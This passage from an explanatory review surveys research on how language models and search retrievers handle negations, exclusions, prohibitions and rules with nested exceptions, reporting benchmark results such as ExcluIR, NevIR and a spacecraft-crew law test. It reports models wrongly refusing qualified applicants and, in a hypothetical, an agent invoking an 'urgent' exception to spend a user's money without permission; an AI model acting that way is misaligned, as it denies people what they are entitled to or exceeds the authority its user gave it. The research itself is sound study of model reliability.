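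Rana made the more relevant comparison, between the same item with and without the prohibition. The prohibition raised the word's probability in 27% of the items where the model disobeyed, but also in 13% of the items where it obeyed, so the first figure does not show that priming caused more than a quarter of failures. The model disobeyed in about 41% of the items where the probability had risen and in about 22% of the others. Priming thus makes failure more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. In 40% of failures the prohibition had lowered the word's probability noticeably but not enough, and in the remaining 33% it had hardly changed it.

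A similar check ruled out another supposed sign of priming. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. Rana added this comparison when revising the paper, after correcting several other errors and rerunning all the experiments.

Priming matters most for words the model would rarely have used. Among the 1,004 items with a pressure below 0.2, the prohibition raised the word's probability by an average of 0.41 in the 62 failures and lowered it by an average of 0.02 in the 942 successes. The average change across all 1,004 was close to zero. People usually exclude default options, and for those the more common problem is that the prohibition is too weak. Rana did not test prohibitions that avoid naming the word, so the experiment does not show how many failures that wording would prevent.

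A forbidden concept remains detectable inside the model even when the model obeys. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) gave three open models tasks such as describing an arctic environment. Some prompts asked them to include a white bear, some told them not to mention one, and some did not refer to it. Simple classifiers estimated from the models' vectors whether the concept was present. The signal was generally strongest when the prompt requested the bear, weaker when the bear was forbidden, and much weaker when the prompt did not refer to it.

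Responses to prompts that prohibited a concept were also slightly closer in meaning to that concept than responses to prompts that didn't mention it. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. The classifier results are partly unsurprising, because a prompt that names the bear contains information about bears. Prompts that described the animal without naming it gave similar results, but a description also contains information about bears.

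Larger commercial models show the same order. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked Claude models to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums". When told not to think about the word, the models still represented it more strongly than normal, but less strongly than when told to think about it. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) found the same difference between "imagine" and "do not think about" in a model that processes images. None of these three studies found, as a general pattern, the human white bear effect in its strongest form, in which forbidding a concept activates it more than requesting it does.

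One proposed explanation is that a model must keep a forbidden concept active to check its output against it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) argues that when a model is told not to reveal an answer, this checking ties the rest of its text to the answer even if the model never states it. Ramnauth and Scassellati consider the same explanation but note that their measurements cannot show whether the lingering concept helps the model obey, hinders it or has no effect.

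### Where the three accounts differ

Zhou and colleagues, Yoon and colleagues, and Rana all describe a correction that counteracts the model's tendency to give the likeliest answer. In each account, the correction is usually present, and the model fails when that tendency overrides it. They disagree about what the correction consists of and what causes it to fail.

Zhou and colleagues emphasise construction, while Yoon and colleagues give suppression a larger role, but the two groups mean different things by suppression. Zhou's group looked for lower scores on words related to the negated concept, such as "amphibian", and Yoon's group looked for weaker support for the original answer, such as "Madrid". Both groups also found that models promote suitable alternatives. But a model that precisely represented "not the capital of France" should not favour Paris, so favouring such answers suggests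 that models often construct only a rough idea of the right category.

The findings conflict more sharply over late attention. In Zhou and colleagues' sentences, it brings back the wrong answer, and switching it off helps. In Rana's prompts, it lowers the forbidden word's score, while the feed-forward layers raise it. The tasks may explain the difference, because the wrong answer "frog" does not appear in the sentence about amphibians, whereas "Do not use the word Paris" contains the word to avoid. Earlier research had found attention heads that lower the scores of words they attend to, and such heads can act on "Paris" but not on a "frog" that is absent from the prompt. The models' training may matter too, because Zhou and colleagues deliberately used models without instruction fine-tuning. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026), a study of a much older and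 smaller model, suggests that the effect of individual heads can also depend on the sentences. Disabling a few middle-layer heads weakened the response to negation on one set of sentences and slightly strengthened it on another.

The three main studies analyzed the internals of models with at most about 12 billion parameters, and the answers were a single word or a short phrase. An agent, by contrast, may reason at length before it acts, and its tool calls contain many interdependent choices. Lindsey measured much larger models, but the results show only that a forbidden word stays active, not why a model would go on to use it.

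## Why do searches return what the user excluded?

Many search tools rank pages by how closely they match the topic of the request, and the thing the user wants to avoid is part of that topic. A search for "restaurants not serving Chinese food" can therefore return mostly Chinese restaurants, and an agent that searches before it chooses can only pick from those results. In *E-SENS*, Kim, Myung and Han (2026) tested four search models on queries that excluded something. The excluded document was among the first five results for 73% to 89% of the queries, depending on the model.

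### How search by embeddings works

A retriever is a program that picks documents from a large collection. Older retrievers such as BM25 match words, and they rank a page higher if it contains more of the words in the query. Many newer ones use embeddings. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, and its training gives texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes the documents' vectors in advance. When a query arrives, it encodes the query and ranks the documents by cosine similarity:

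cosine similarity of a and b = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b means multiplying the matching numbers in the two vectors and adding up the results. The similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, which rarely have a clear meaning individually. In this invented example there are only four, and each stands for a topic:

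| Text | Restaurants | Chinese food | Italian food | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query: "restaurants serving Chinese food" | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Query: "restaurants not serving Chinese food" | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Page about a Chinese restaurant | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Page about an Italian restaurant | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Bus timetable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the query with "not", the Chinese restaurant scores (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.995 × 0.943) = 0.97, and the Italian restaurant scores 0.46. Without the "not", the scores would be 1.00 and 0.32. The negation moves both scores in the right direction, but the Chinese restaurant still comes first.

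Real encoders behave similarly. *LogiCoL* (2025) compares queries such as "Films that are set in Libya and Tunisia" and "Films set in Libya, but not in Tunisia". No film can satisfy both, yet documents' similarity scores for the two kinds of query had a correlation of 0.88. Some correlation is inevitable because both queries are about films set in Libya, but one this high means the "not" can have little effect on the ranking.

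The pages a user wants may also share few words with the exclusion. *CoDeR* (Yin, Tang and Du, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who wants a quiet hotel away from noisy nightlife. A review praising quiet back rooms and soundproofing shares fewer words with that request than a review complaining about noisy nightlife.

### ExcluIR and the limits of training

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) released *ExcluIR*, the first benchmark dedicated to exclusions in document search. They had ChatGPT write queries from pairs of related documents, requesting one document and ruling out the other. One query was about who was involved in the film *Blow* aside from Bob Dylan. Seventeen workers checked and corrected the test queries, leaving 3,452. They did not check the 70,293 training queries.

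The main measure was the share of queries for which the retriever ranked the wanted document above the excluded one. Random ranking would score 50%, and people score 100%. The table shows retrievers trained on ordinary questions, then the same types of retriever trained on those questions plus the ExcluIR queries.

| Retriever | How it finds documents | Ordinary training | With ExcluIR queries |
|---|---|---|---|
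| BM25 | Matches words | 53.5% | Not trained |
| DPR | Compares one vector per text | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| GTR | Compares one vector per text | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| ColBERT | Compares one vector per token | 60.0% | 59.7% |
| GENRE | Generates the document's title | 58.7% | 70.5% |
| NCI | Generates a code for the document | 56.8% | 73.0% |
| SEAL | Generates phrases from the document | 60.0% | 78.0% |

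Retrievers that generate a title, code or phrase gained most from the training. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the retrievers' design, which lets the model draw on every word of the query, including "besides", at each step. But these retrievers often perform poorly on documents they were not trained on, which is a serious drawback for an agent searching a shop whose stock keeps changing.

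ColBERT did not improve because of how it scores documents. It finds the document's best match for each query token and adds up the scores. When a query excludes the band the Decemberists, the band's name matches the excluded document strongly. The word "exclude" matches almost nothing, so it adds little to the score and cannot subtract from it.

Even SEAL, the best of these retrievers after training, scored 22 percentage points below people. It returned the excluded document as its first result for about 18% of queries.

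Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that a single query vector must fail when the wanted and excluded documents have nearly the same vector. The proof is flawed, because it assumes both that the two document vectors almost coincide and that some query gives them very different scores. A weaker limit does hold. If every vector has length 1, then for any query:

difference between the scores of A and B ≤ √(2 − 2 × cosine similarity of A and B)

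Two documents with a similarity of 0.98 can differ in score by at most 0.2. A retriever can still rank them correctly, but with little margin for error.

### Paired queries

ExcluIR puts the negation in the query, while an earlier benchmark, NevIR, puts it in the documents. Each NevIR item has two documents that differ only in a negation, such as whether a box is locked or unlocked, and one query for each document. A system gets credit only if it ranks the documents correctly for both queries, so random ranking would score 25%.

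van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, tested older and newer systems, including rerankers. A reranker reorders a short list that a retriever has already found. It reads the query and the documents together, which is slower than comparing vectors computed separately.

| System | Type | Both queries right |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Word matching | 2.0% |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | Embeddings | 22.6% |
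| GritLM-7B | Embeddings | 39.0% |
| MonoT5-3B | Reranker | 50.6% |
| jina-reranker-v2 | Reranker | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o | Language model as reranker | 70.1% |
| o3-mini | Language model as reranker | 77.3% |

A system that ignores negations will tend to rank the same document first for both queries and get no credit for the pair, so it can score below 25% without reversing negations. People score 100% on this test too. The two OpenAI language models are now several generations old, so current models probably do better.

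Training on one benchmark did not reliably improve results on the other. Of the four types of model that van den Elsen and colleagues trained, only the MonoT5 reranker improved on ExcluIR after training on NevIR, and vice versa. Petcu and colleagues found that models learned NevIR faster when the training data had a balanced mix of negation types.

Such training can also make ordinary search worse. Van den Elsen and colleagues found that the version of one embedding model that did best on NevIR scored 50.1% there but only 0.06 out of 1 on ordinary web queries. The version they selected for both abilities scored 48.9% on NevIR and 0.20 on web queries.

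### E-SENS

Kim and colleagues' method, E-SENS, needs no training and leaves the stored document vectors unchanged. It handles an exclusion in four steps:

1. A language model, GPT-4o mini, splits the query in two. "Location of Friday Harbor Airport without bringing up Dayton International Airport" becomes a target query, "location of Friday Harbor Airport", and a trap query, "Dayton International Airport".
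2. The retriever scores every document against the original query and against the trap query.
3. The program rescales each set of scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.
4. It subtracts a share of the trap score and ranks the documents by the result:

final score = score for the original query − β × score for the trap query

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. In the restaurant example, the trap query is "Chinese food". After rescaling, the Chinese restaurant scores 1 for both queries, while the Italian restaurant scores 0.47 for the original query and 0 for the trap. With β = 0.3, the Chinese restaurant still leads by 0.70 to 0.47. With β = 0.6, its score falls to 0.40 and the Italian restaurant comes first.

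Kim and colleagues tested E-SENS on the 3,452 ExcluIR queries, searching all 90,406 documents. These are the results for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small:

| Penalty β | Wanted document in first five | Excluded document in first five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8% | 87.9% |
| 0.1 | 93.8% | 79.6% |
| 0.3 | 93.7% | 54.3% |
| 0.5 | 92.5% | 23.9% |
| 0.7 | 90.5% | 7.9% |
| 1.0 | 79.9% | 3.6% |

A moderate penalty removes most of the documents the user excluded with little harm to the other results, but a strong penalty also removes documents the user wants. The same happened with the other three models.

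The simpler change of deleting the exclusion and searching with the target query alone worked almost as well. The excluded document appeared in the first five results for 27% to 35% of queries, down from 73% to 89%, while the share of searches that found the wanted document fell by only about one percentage point. Much of the problem therefore comes from naming the excluded thing in the search. Deleting it does not solve the problem completely, because the excluded documents in ExcluIR are also related to what the user wants.

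E-SENS helped much less on a smaller set of 323 queries containing "not". With β = 0.3, every model still returned the excluded passage in the first five results for more than 95% of queries. The collection had only 646 passages, so few others could take its place.

### When a penalty removes too much

Kim and colleagues found that the penalty sometimes lowered the rank of correct documents that mentioned the excluded thing only in passing, such as a page about a suitable film whose cast list included an excluded actor. The penalty applies to whole documents, so it doesn't distinguish a brief mention from the main subject.

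Subtraction can also remove what the wanted and excluded topics have in common. Krasakis, Yates and Kanoulas (2025), in *Constructing Set-Compositional and Negated Representations for First-Stage Ranking*, illustrate this with a search for birds of Colombia that do not live in Venezuela. Their retriever represents a query as a list of weighted words:

- Birds of Colombia: birds 1, fly 1, Colombia 1, Andes 1
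- Birds of Venezuela: birds 1, fly 1, Venezuela 1, Andes 1

Subtracting the second list from the first leaves only "Colombia" at 1 and "Venezuela" at −1, so the search is no longer about birds. Krasakis and colleagues instead subtract only the words that aren't in the first list. This keeps "birds", "fly" and "Andes" and still penalises "Venezuela".

Errors can also arise when a language model splits the query. DEO, a method from Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), uses a language model to write several wanted and unwanted sub-queries, then moves the query's vector towards the wanted ones and away from the unwanted ones. In the paper's example, the user asks about the town of Bayreuth and the art form photomontage, but wants no examples of photomontage. All three wanted sub-queries concern Bayreuth, and the unwanted ones include biographies of photomontage artists, which the user never excluded.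 This is the kind of scope error described earlier, and here it affects the search itself. DEO improved results on several benchmarks, but on NevIR it raised one embedding model's score only from 26.7% to 29.3%.

In CoDeR, Yin and colleagues train a second encoder instead of splitting the query. The first encoder scores whether a document is on topic, and the second scores whether it respects the exclusion. One version discards documents with a low second score and ranks the rest by a weighted average of the two scores. On ExcluIR, an excluded document appeared in the first two results for 96.1% of queries with BGE, an ordinary embedding model, 51.1% with DEO and 45.0% with the better version of CoDeR. CoDeR had an advantage because its second encoder had trained on 800 other queries from ExcluIR and 800 from NevIR.

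Adding an ordinary reranker to BGE did not help on ExcluIR. The first excluded document appeared at an average position of 1.75 before reranking and 1.79 after. This result may not apply to every reranker. Yin and colleagues used one from the BGE family, whose members scored between 32% and 44% on NevIR, well below the best rerankers.

### Combining "and", "or" and "not"

Requests often combine conditions, such as a hotel with a pool and parking but no nightclub. *Enhancing Retrieval Systems with Inference-Time Logical Reasoning* (2025) proposes scoring each condition separately and combining the scores according to the logic of the request. A search for "(A or B) and not C" would need three scores for each document.

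*Reproducing Complex Set-Compositional Information Retrieval* (Degenhart, Timman and colleagues, 2026) compared retrievers on such queries. On QUEST, a set of queries about Wikipedia topics, the best retrievers found only about 42% of the correct documents in their first 100 results. Queries with "not" were among the hardest, and retrievers did worse as the number of conditions grew from one to three.

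The researchers then built LIMIT+, a collection of invented people with lists of things they like. One query asks who likes Thin Mints but not the Los Angeles Rams. General knowledge about which topics go together is little help with such queries. GritLM-7B, one of the best retrievers on QUEST, found 9% of the correct documents on LIMIT+. BM25 found 84%, up from 20% on QUEST.

BM25's high score comes from a measure that counts how many correct documents a search finds and ignores any excluded ones returned with them, so it doesn't show that BM25 can handle "not". If a user asks for people who like Thin Mints but not the Rams, BM25 can find the Thin Mints fans by matching the name, but it will also favour people who like the Rams. On ExcluIR, where the order of the wanted and excluded documents matters, BM25 scored barely above chance.

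Krasakis and colleagues' selective subtraction helped with simple exclusions of the form "A but not B". On QUEST, it raised the ranking score from 0.10 to 0.19, out of a maximum of 1. Across all query types, however, it found fewer of the correct documents than the retriever it was built on.

Language models did much better when Degenhart and colleagues gave them a short list containing every correct document. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, had ranking scores of 0.89 on QUEST and 0.97 on LIMIT+. The lists were easier than real search results, because each contained only ten wrong documents, five of them clearly irrelevant. Still, the gap suggests that finding suitable documents is a bigger obstacle than recognising them.

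### What an agent can do with the results

An agent can often recover when the results contain both wanted and excluded items, because it still has the user's request and can reject the excluded ones. In Kim and colleagues' test without a penalty, the wanted document was in the first five results for about 94% of queries, usually alongside the excluded one. But if the user ruled out Chinese restaurants and all five results are Chinese restaurants, the agent must search again.

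Excluded results also give the agent more text about what it should avoid. Earlier experiments found that naming a forbidden word can make a model more likely to use it, though they did not test whole retrieved pages. Yin and colleagues tested how search results affect answers on just 20 NevIR questions. A language model answered six correctly with results from BGE and eight with results from the better version of CoDeR, a difference too small to be informative.

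The results for target queries suggest that an agent can search for "restaurants near the station", without mentioning Chinese food, and then remove any Chinese restaurants from the results. The agent has to keep the exclusion in its own instructions, because the search will still return some Chinese restaurants. Where the excluded property is a database field, such as a brand, an exact filter can remove matching items before the agent sees the results.

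## Can models apply a rule that has exceptions?

Strong models usually apply a rule with one exception correctly. When the exception itself has an exception, some have made the same mistake every time. However, results differ greatly between models and can change within weeks.

Suppose a user tells an agent that manages a calendar: "Decline every Friday meeting, except with clients, unless the client meeting starts after four." The request has three layers:

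1. The agent should decline Friday meetings.
2. Client meetings are an exception, so the agent should keep them.
3. Client meetings that start after four are an exception to that exception, so the agent should decline them after all.

The agent should therefore keep a Friday meeting only if it is with a client and does not start after four:

decline = not (with a client and not after four) = not with a client, or after four

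| With a client? | Starts after four? | Correct action | Agent ignores both exceptions | Agent ignores only "unless" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| No | Yes | Decline | Decline | Decline |
| Yes | No | Keep | **Decline** (wrong) | Keep |
| Yes | Yes | Decline | Decline | **Keep** (wrong) |

Each mistake produces the wrong action in only one of the four cases, so a user with few client meetings on Fridays might not notice it for weeks. *From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this "silent scope omission", in which the model applies the general rule and drops a nested exception, but the output still looks right.

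The agent may also learn the facts one at a time. If it knows only that a meeting is on Friday, it should plan to decline. If it then finds a client on the guest list, it should keep the meeting, and if it later learns that the meeting starts at five o'clock, it should decline after all. This is default reasoning, in which a conclusion holds until an exception applies. Unlike in ordinary deduction, a new fact can overturn a valid conclusion, and a further fact can restore it. Raymond Reiter published a formal logic for default reasoning in 1980.

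### Who may fly the spacecraft?

In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested eight models on 225 scenarios from four domains, though not every model on every domain. Two domains were requirements for British citizenship, one was an invented law on spacecraft crews, and one was an invented insurance policy for building projects. Each prompt contained the rules and the facts of one case. The model had to decide whether the applicant qualified or the policy covered the claim, and the study used its majority answer from three runs.

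The frontier models made no mistakes on the citizenship requirements, which offer several ways to qualify but do not nest exceptions as deeply as the other two domains. The spacecraft law has four layers:

- Crew members need at least 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- People aged 60 or over are exempt.
- The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt, whatever their age or mission.

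An applicant therefore meets the requirement in any of three ways:

(500 hours and a licence) or (aged 60 or over and not orbital) or (1,000 hours)

In March 2026, GPT-5.4 answered all 68 spacecraft scenarios correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 62, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 and the smaller GPT-5-mini answered 51. In every run, both Claude models rejected a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours and no licence, apparently because they treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it depended on age. Simpson and colleagues ran Opus ten times on each of the seven scenarios it had missed, and all 70 answers were wrong, so taking the most common answer from several runs would not have helped.

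These error rates probably overstate how often models would make such mistakes in ordinary cases, because the researchers wrote 20 of the 68 scenarios after seeing where models failed. The rates still show that a model can consistently misread a rule.

All seven of Opus's errors were wrong refusals. The researchers tried to correct them with a prompt that told the model to evaluate each exemption independently and warned it about chains of exceptions. Wrong refusals fell from seven to four, but wrong approvals rose from zero to 20, and correct answers fell from 61 to 44. Opus now approved applicants with 499 flight hours, applicants with expired medical certificates, and older applicants for orbital missions. With the same prompt, GPT-5.4 gave only one fewer correct answer. The researchers tried only one revised prompt, so another wording might have worked.

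By April, most of the original failures had disappeared. With the original prompt and under the same model name, Opus 4.6 answered 67 of the 68 scenarios correctly, while Sonnet 4.6 fell from 62 to 60. GPT-5.4 missed two of the 58 insurance scenarios in March, but in April it answered all 58 correctly, along with 16 new ones.

Simpson and colleagues attribute these shifts to unannounced changes in the models. Their own software is another possible cause, since a fault in it had earlier cut GPT-5.3's score on 11 scenarios from seven to three. They also withdrew a finding about GPT-5.4 that they could not reproduce.

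The researchers then wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios. GPT-5.4 answered all of them correctly at low reasoning effort. At its default setting it missed one, as did Sonnet 4.6, and the newer Claude Opus 4.7 missed two. All three missed the same scenario, a claim on a £200 million project. The policy gives projects of that size extra cover, but this claim had already failed an earlier condition, so the extra cover did not apply. GPT-5.4 reasoned at the low setting but did no extended reasoning at its default, which may explain the difference, although one scenario is weak evidence.

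### Letting a solver apply the rule

Simpson and colleagues propose dividing the work. A language model reads the source text and writes the rules in a restricted formal language. A solver, which is a program that evaluates logical formulas exactly, then applies them to each case. For the calendar, the model would write something like this:

`decline = (not with_client) or (start_time > 16:00)`

The solver always gives the same answer for the same facts, and updating the language model does not change existing rules. The solver also treats a meeting at exactly four o'clock the same way every time. Models can make mistakes at such boundaries. In March, GPT-5.4 wrongly rejected a claim on a £500 million project, exactly where one insurance exception begins, but accepted the same claim at £800 million.

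The solver cannot check whether the rule is right. If the model leaves out the part about the start time, the solver will keep every late client meeting. Somebody has to check the formula to find that mistake, but checking one short formula is easier than checking each decision. The researchers' system tests new rules on cases with known answers before using them.

All three researchers work for Aethis, which develops the solver. The solver's perfect score on the 225 scenarios is weak evidence, because the study measured agreement with the same formal rules the solver applied. No language model wrote those rules, so the score also does not show how well models write them.

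A more independent test used 949 cases from nine tasks in LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions that other researchers created. Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the relevant facts from each text, and the solver applied the rule. Together they answered 900 correctly. Results differed greatly between the three tasks that the study's researchers picked and the six they drew at random.

| System | Three chosen tasks (99 cases) | Six random tasks (850 cases) | All 949 cases |
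|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 with the solver | 97.0% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 alone | 75.8% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Opus 4.7 alone | 88.9% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 89.9% | 59.5% | 62.7% |

On the random tasks, the solver's lead over the two Claude models was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5.4's low score there comes largely from the standard LegalBench prompt, which includes worked examples. On one task, GPT-5.4 answered yes to almost every question with those examples and got 53.9% right, compared with 92.9% without them.

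The large gains are on the three tasks that require combining several conditions. The researchers chose these tasks because they suited the solver, and they had seen the test cases while adjusting their system, so these gains are less independent evidence for the solver than the other results.

The benefit may also shrink as models improve. On one of the chosen tasks, deciding whether evidence counts as hearsay, adding the solver raised Sonnet 4.6's score from 76.6% to 90.4%, but the stronger Opus 4.7's score only from 83.0% to 86.2%.

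*LOGicalThought* (Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method. A language model turns the relevant rules and their exceptions into a logic program, and a reasoning engine runs it. The model then makes the final decision with the program and its results in the prompt. Across six older models and four sets of questions, accuracy was on average 4.4 percentage points higher than with the best ordinary prompt. On statements that contained exceptions, the gain reached 5.5 points on one set, but accuracy fell by 0.8 points on contracts. The method discards any rule that the engine cannot compile, so an exception can disappear before the model decides.

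### Keeping the first conclusion

In the spacecraft test, the model had all the facts at once. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) examines what happens when an exception appears after a model has reached a conclusion. Only the known facts change in this test. The next section covers the separate problem of users changing the request itself.

The researchers generated 900 conversations. Each began with general rules and a question, then added one fact at a time. After each fact, the model had to say whether the conclusion held. The rules used made-up words such as "Kitylu" so that models could not rely on memorised exceptions, such as penguins being birds that cannot fly. A program worked out the correct answer at every step.

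The main comparison covers turns where the model had just answered yes. In the default reasoning conversations, GPT-5.1 answered correctly about 97% of the time when the next fact supported the conclusion, but only 3.5% of the time when the next fact defeated it. When it got the second kind wrong, it had almost always stuck with yes.

Some models recognised the exception but did not act on it. After each answer, the researchers asked whether the new fact had strengthened or weakened the conclusion. When the answer should have changed, GPT-5-mini correctly reported a weakening 95.4% of the time but gave the correct new answer only 20.3% of the time. The workplace agents that wrote down a rule and then broke it showed a similar gap. When the researchers instead asked several open models about the new fact's effect before asking for an answer, most revised their answers even less reliably.

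Without reasoning, Qwen3 32B was 67 percentage points less accurate on facts that defeated its conclusion than on facts that supported it. Turning reasoning on reduced the gap to less than one point. But GPT-5-mini, which also reasons before it answers, had a 67-point gap.

The gap also depended on the type of rule. In other conversations, the rules described properties that members of a category inherit, and an exception could block the inheritance. GPT-5-mini had almost no gap there, and GPT-5.1's fell from 94 points to 25. A model that often fails to revise its first conclusion in one kind of problem may revise it readily in another. Sadhu and colleagues did not test people, so it is unclear how hard people would find these puzzles.

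A calendar agent could make the same mistake if it decides to decline a meeting as soon as it sees that the meeting is on Friday, before opening the guest list. It would have no early conclusion to defend if it collected the guest list and start time before deciding.

### Missed and wrongly invoked exceptions

An agent can miss an exception that applies or invoke one that does not, and the harm depends on the request. If a user says "delete everything except the invoices" and the agent misses the exception, it deletes the invoices too. An agent told to "ask before you buy anything, unless it is urgent" may wrongly treat a purchase as urgent and spend the user's money without permission.

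*CONTEXTADAPT* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2026) measured both errors in 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Its scenarios cover honesty, confidentiality and autonomy in medicine, law, finance and national security, and 24 of them test recognised exceptions to professional rules. For example, a doctor may sometimes withhold information if disclosing it would seriously harm the patient. The models received only the scenario, so they had to know the rule and its exception already.

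Models missed an exception in 3.5% of the relevant responses and wrongly invoked one in 1.3%. They averaged 86.7% on cases close to the limit of an exception, compared with 95.9% across all the main scenarios. The borderline average is unstable, however, ranging from 80.2% to 94.6% when the researchers left out one group of similar scenarios at a time. Three of the language models tested also did the scoring, and no professional checked the expected answers.

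A second experiment suggests that models invoke exceptions more readily when a lot is at stake. In medicine, a serious enough danger can justify breaking confidentiality. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi wrote milder and more serious versions of the same situation, and in both the danger was too small to justify disclosure. Ten of the 12 models still did worse on the more serious version, with Gemma 3 27B's score falling from 92.5% to 30.0%. An agent told to interrupt a meeting only in an emergency might similarly interrupt for anything that sounds alarming.

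The prompt can also change which of the two errors a model makes more often. Opus 4.6's errors were all wrong refusals with the ordinary spacecraft prompt and mostly wrong approvals with the corrective one. Counting only missed exceptions would have made the corrective prompt look like an improvement.

### Why the results differ so much

One study found error rates of a few percent and another found more than 90%, but these results are compatible because the studies set very different tasks. The error rate depends heavily on how deeply the exceptions are nested. In *Test, then Route* (2026), a model applied two realistic rules with a single condition correctly in 98.4% and 96.4% of cases. Activation patching showed that the model determined whether the condition held, then selected the matching action a few layers later. The experiment did not test rules that combine several conditions.

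Chen and colleagues measured the effect of nesting more directly. They collected 2,290 passages from Chinese law, American tax law, European privacy law and company policies, and asked models to mark which clause overrides which. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2 scored 0.22 on passages without exceptions, 0.18 on those with one layer of exceptions and 0.07 on those with exceptions to exceptions. Comparisons between passages of similar length showed that nesting lowered scores more than length did.

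The scores are low even without exceptions because the marking was strict and models also had to identify the exact words. Legally trained annotators at first agreed on the overall structure for only 70.8% of the passages they both marked. The drop from 0.18 to 0.07 is therefore more informative than the scores. Models often found the relevant clauses but attached them to the wrong part of the rule. A model making this mistake with the calendar request would apply "after four" to all meetings instead of only those with clients.

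*ArgGYM* by Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues (2026) is a set of logic problems in which arguments can defeat or restore one another. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also did worse on the more complex problems here, completely solving 57.5% of those in the five simplest levels and 35.0% in the five most complex. Reasoning helped here too, raising Gemma 4 31B's overall score from 14.4% to 27.3%. These problems often require the model to reconstruct a whole argument or change it to produce a given result, so the scores are not error rates for a yes-or-no decision about a meeting.

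Wording the same rule differently changes the results, as the corrective spacecraft prompt and the LegalBench examples showed. Chen and colleagues tried adding an outline that stated when each exception overrode the general rule. The outline helped mainly in cases where an exception applied, and the overall results were mixed. For the calendar, such an outline would list two instructions: decline Friday meetings without clients, and decline Friday client meetings that start after four.

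Differences between models can be just as large. The small GPT-5-nano correctly answered only 21 of 43 scenarios on the English-language requirement for citizenship, where the frontier models made no mistakes. Results can also change under the same model name, as they did for Opus 4.6 between March and April.

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 both got perfect scores on the spacecraft law, which has more layers than the calendar request. So a strong model of late 2026 would probably apply the calendar request correctly when the prompt contains the guest list and the start time. Errors are more likely with a small model, a longer chain of exceptions, or facts that arrive after the agent has decided what to do.

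## Why do models return to the usual or the earlier option?

When a user asks for salad instead of fries, an agent may still order fries for two reasons. Training may have made fries the most likely side dish, and if the user asked for fries earlier, that request is still in the conversation. The strongest models now mostly overcome habits from training when they reason before answering, but changes of mind are harder to handle. In a 2026 test, all eight models solved far fewer tasks when the request changed along the way than when it was complete from the start.

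### Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

Researchers can expose habits from training by altering a well-known problem so that the well-known answer becomes wrong. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, assembled 164 such problems. Of these, 84 were competition mathematics problems with unusual conditions proposed by a language model. A second model and a human checker removed any conditions that made a problem contradictory or unsolvable, or that left its answer unchanged. The other 80 were logic puzzles, altered in ways that made most of them trivial.

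One puzzle altered the rabbit-breeding problem behind the Fibonacci numbers by making the rabbits "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. A reasoning model dismissed this reading as too trivial, treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile and produced the Fibonacci numbers.

With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 32B solved 73% of the original problems from one competition but only 30% of the altered versions. On a second set of problems, it solved 86% of the originals and 31% of the altered versions.

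A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model solved the familiar problem instead. Jang and colleagues therefore used embeddings to compare each paragraph of reasoning with the correct solutions to both versions, and counted the paragraphs that were closer to the original solution. Accuracy changed little until this share reached about 40%, then dropped sharply. The measure is rough, because the two solutions have much of their wording in common. The reasoning returned to the familiar problem in three main ways:

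- The model considered many readings of a simple condition and settled on one that the user had not meant.
- It treated an unusual condition as a typing or translation error. One model did this with a sentence stating that the problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous puzzle about moving discs.
- It used only part of the instructions, usually the last or most noticeable part.

Reasoning often increased these errors. It lowered accuracy on the altered puzzles from 68% to 37% for Qwen3 32B and from 73% to 53% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash. Cutting Qwen3's reasoning short raised its accuracy on the altered competition problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered it on the originals from 73% to 29%. Telling the model that the problem contained no errors raised accuracy on the altered problems to 43% at best.

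Suspecting a mistake is sometimes sensible, since a user who changes one word of a famous puzzle may have misremembered it. There is much less reason to suspect a mistake in an order for salad.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found a similar drop among models of the same period, using 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) shows that the habit persists. It tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 riddles and on altered versions that needed no trick. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is the horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, three days after he arrived.

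| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
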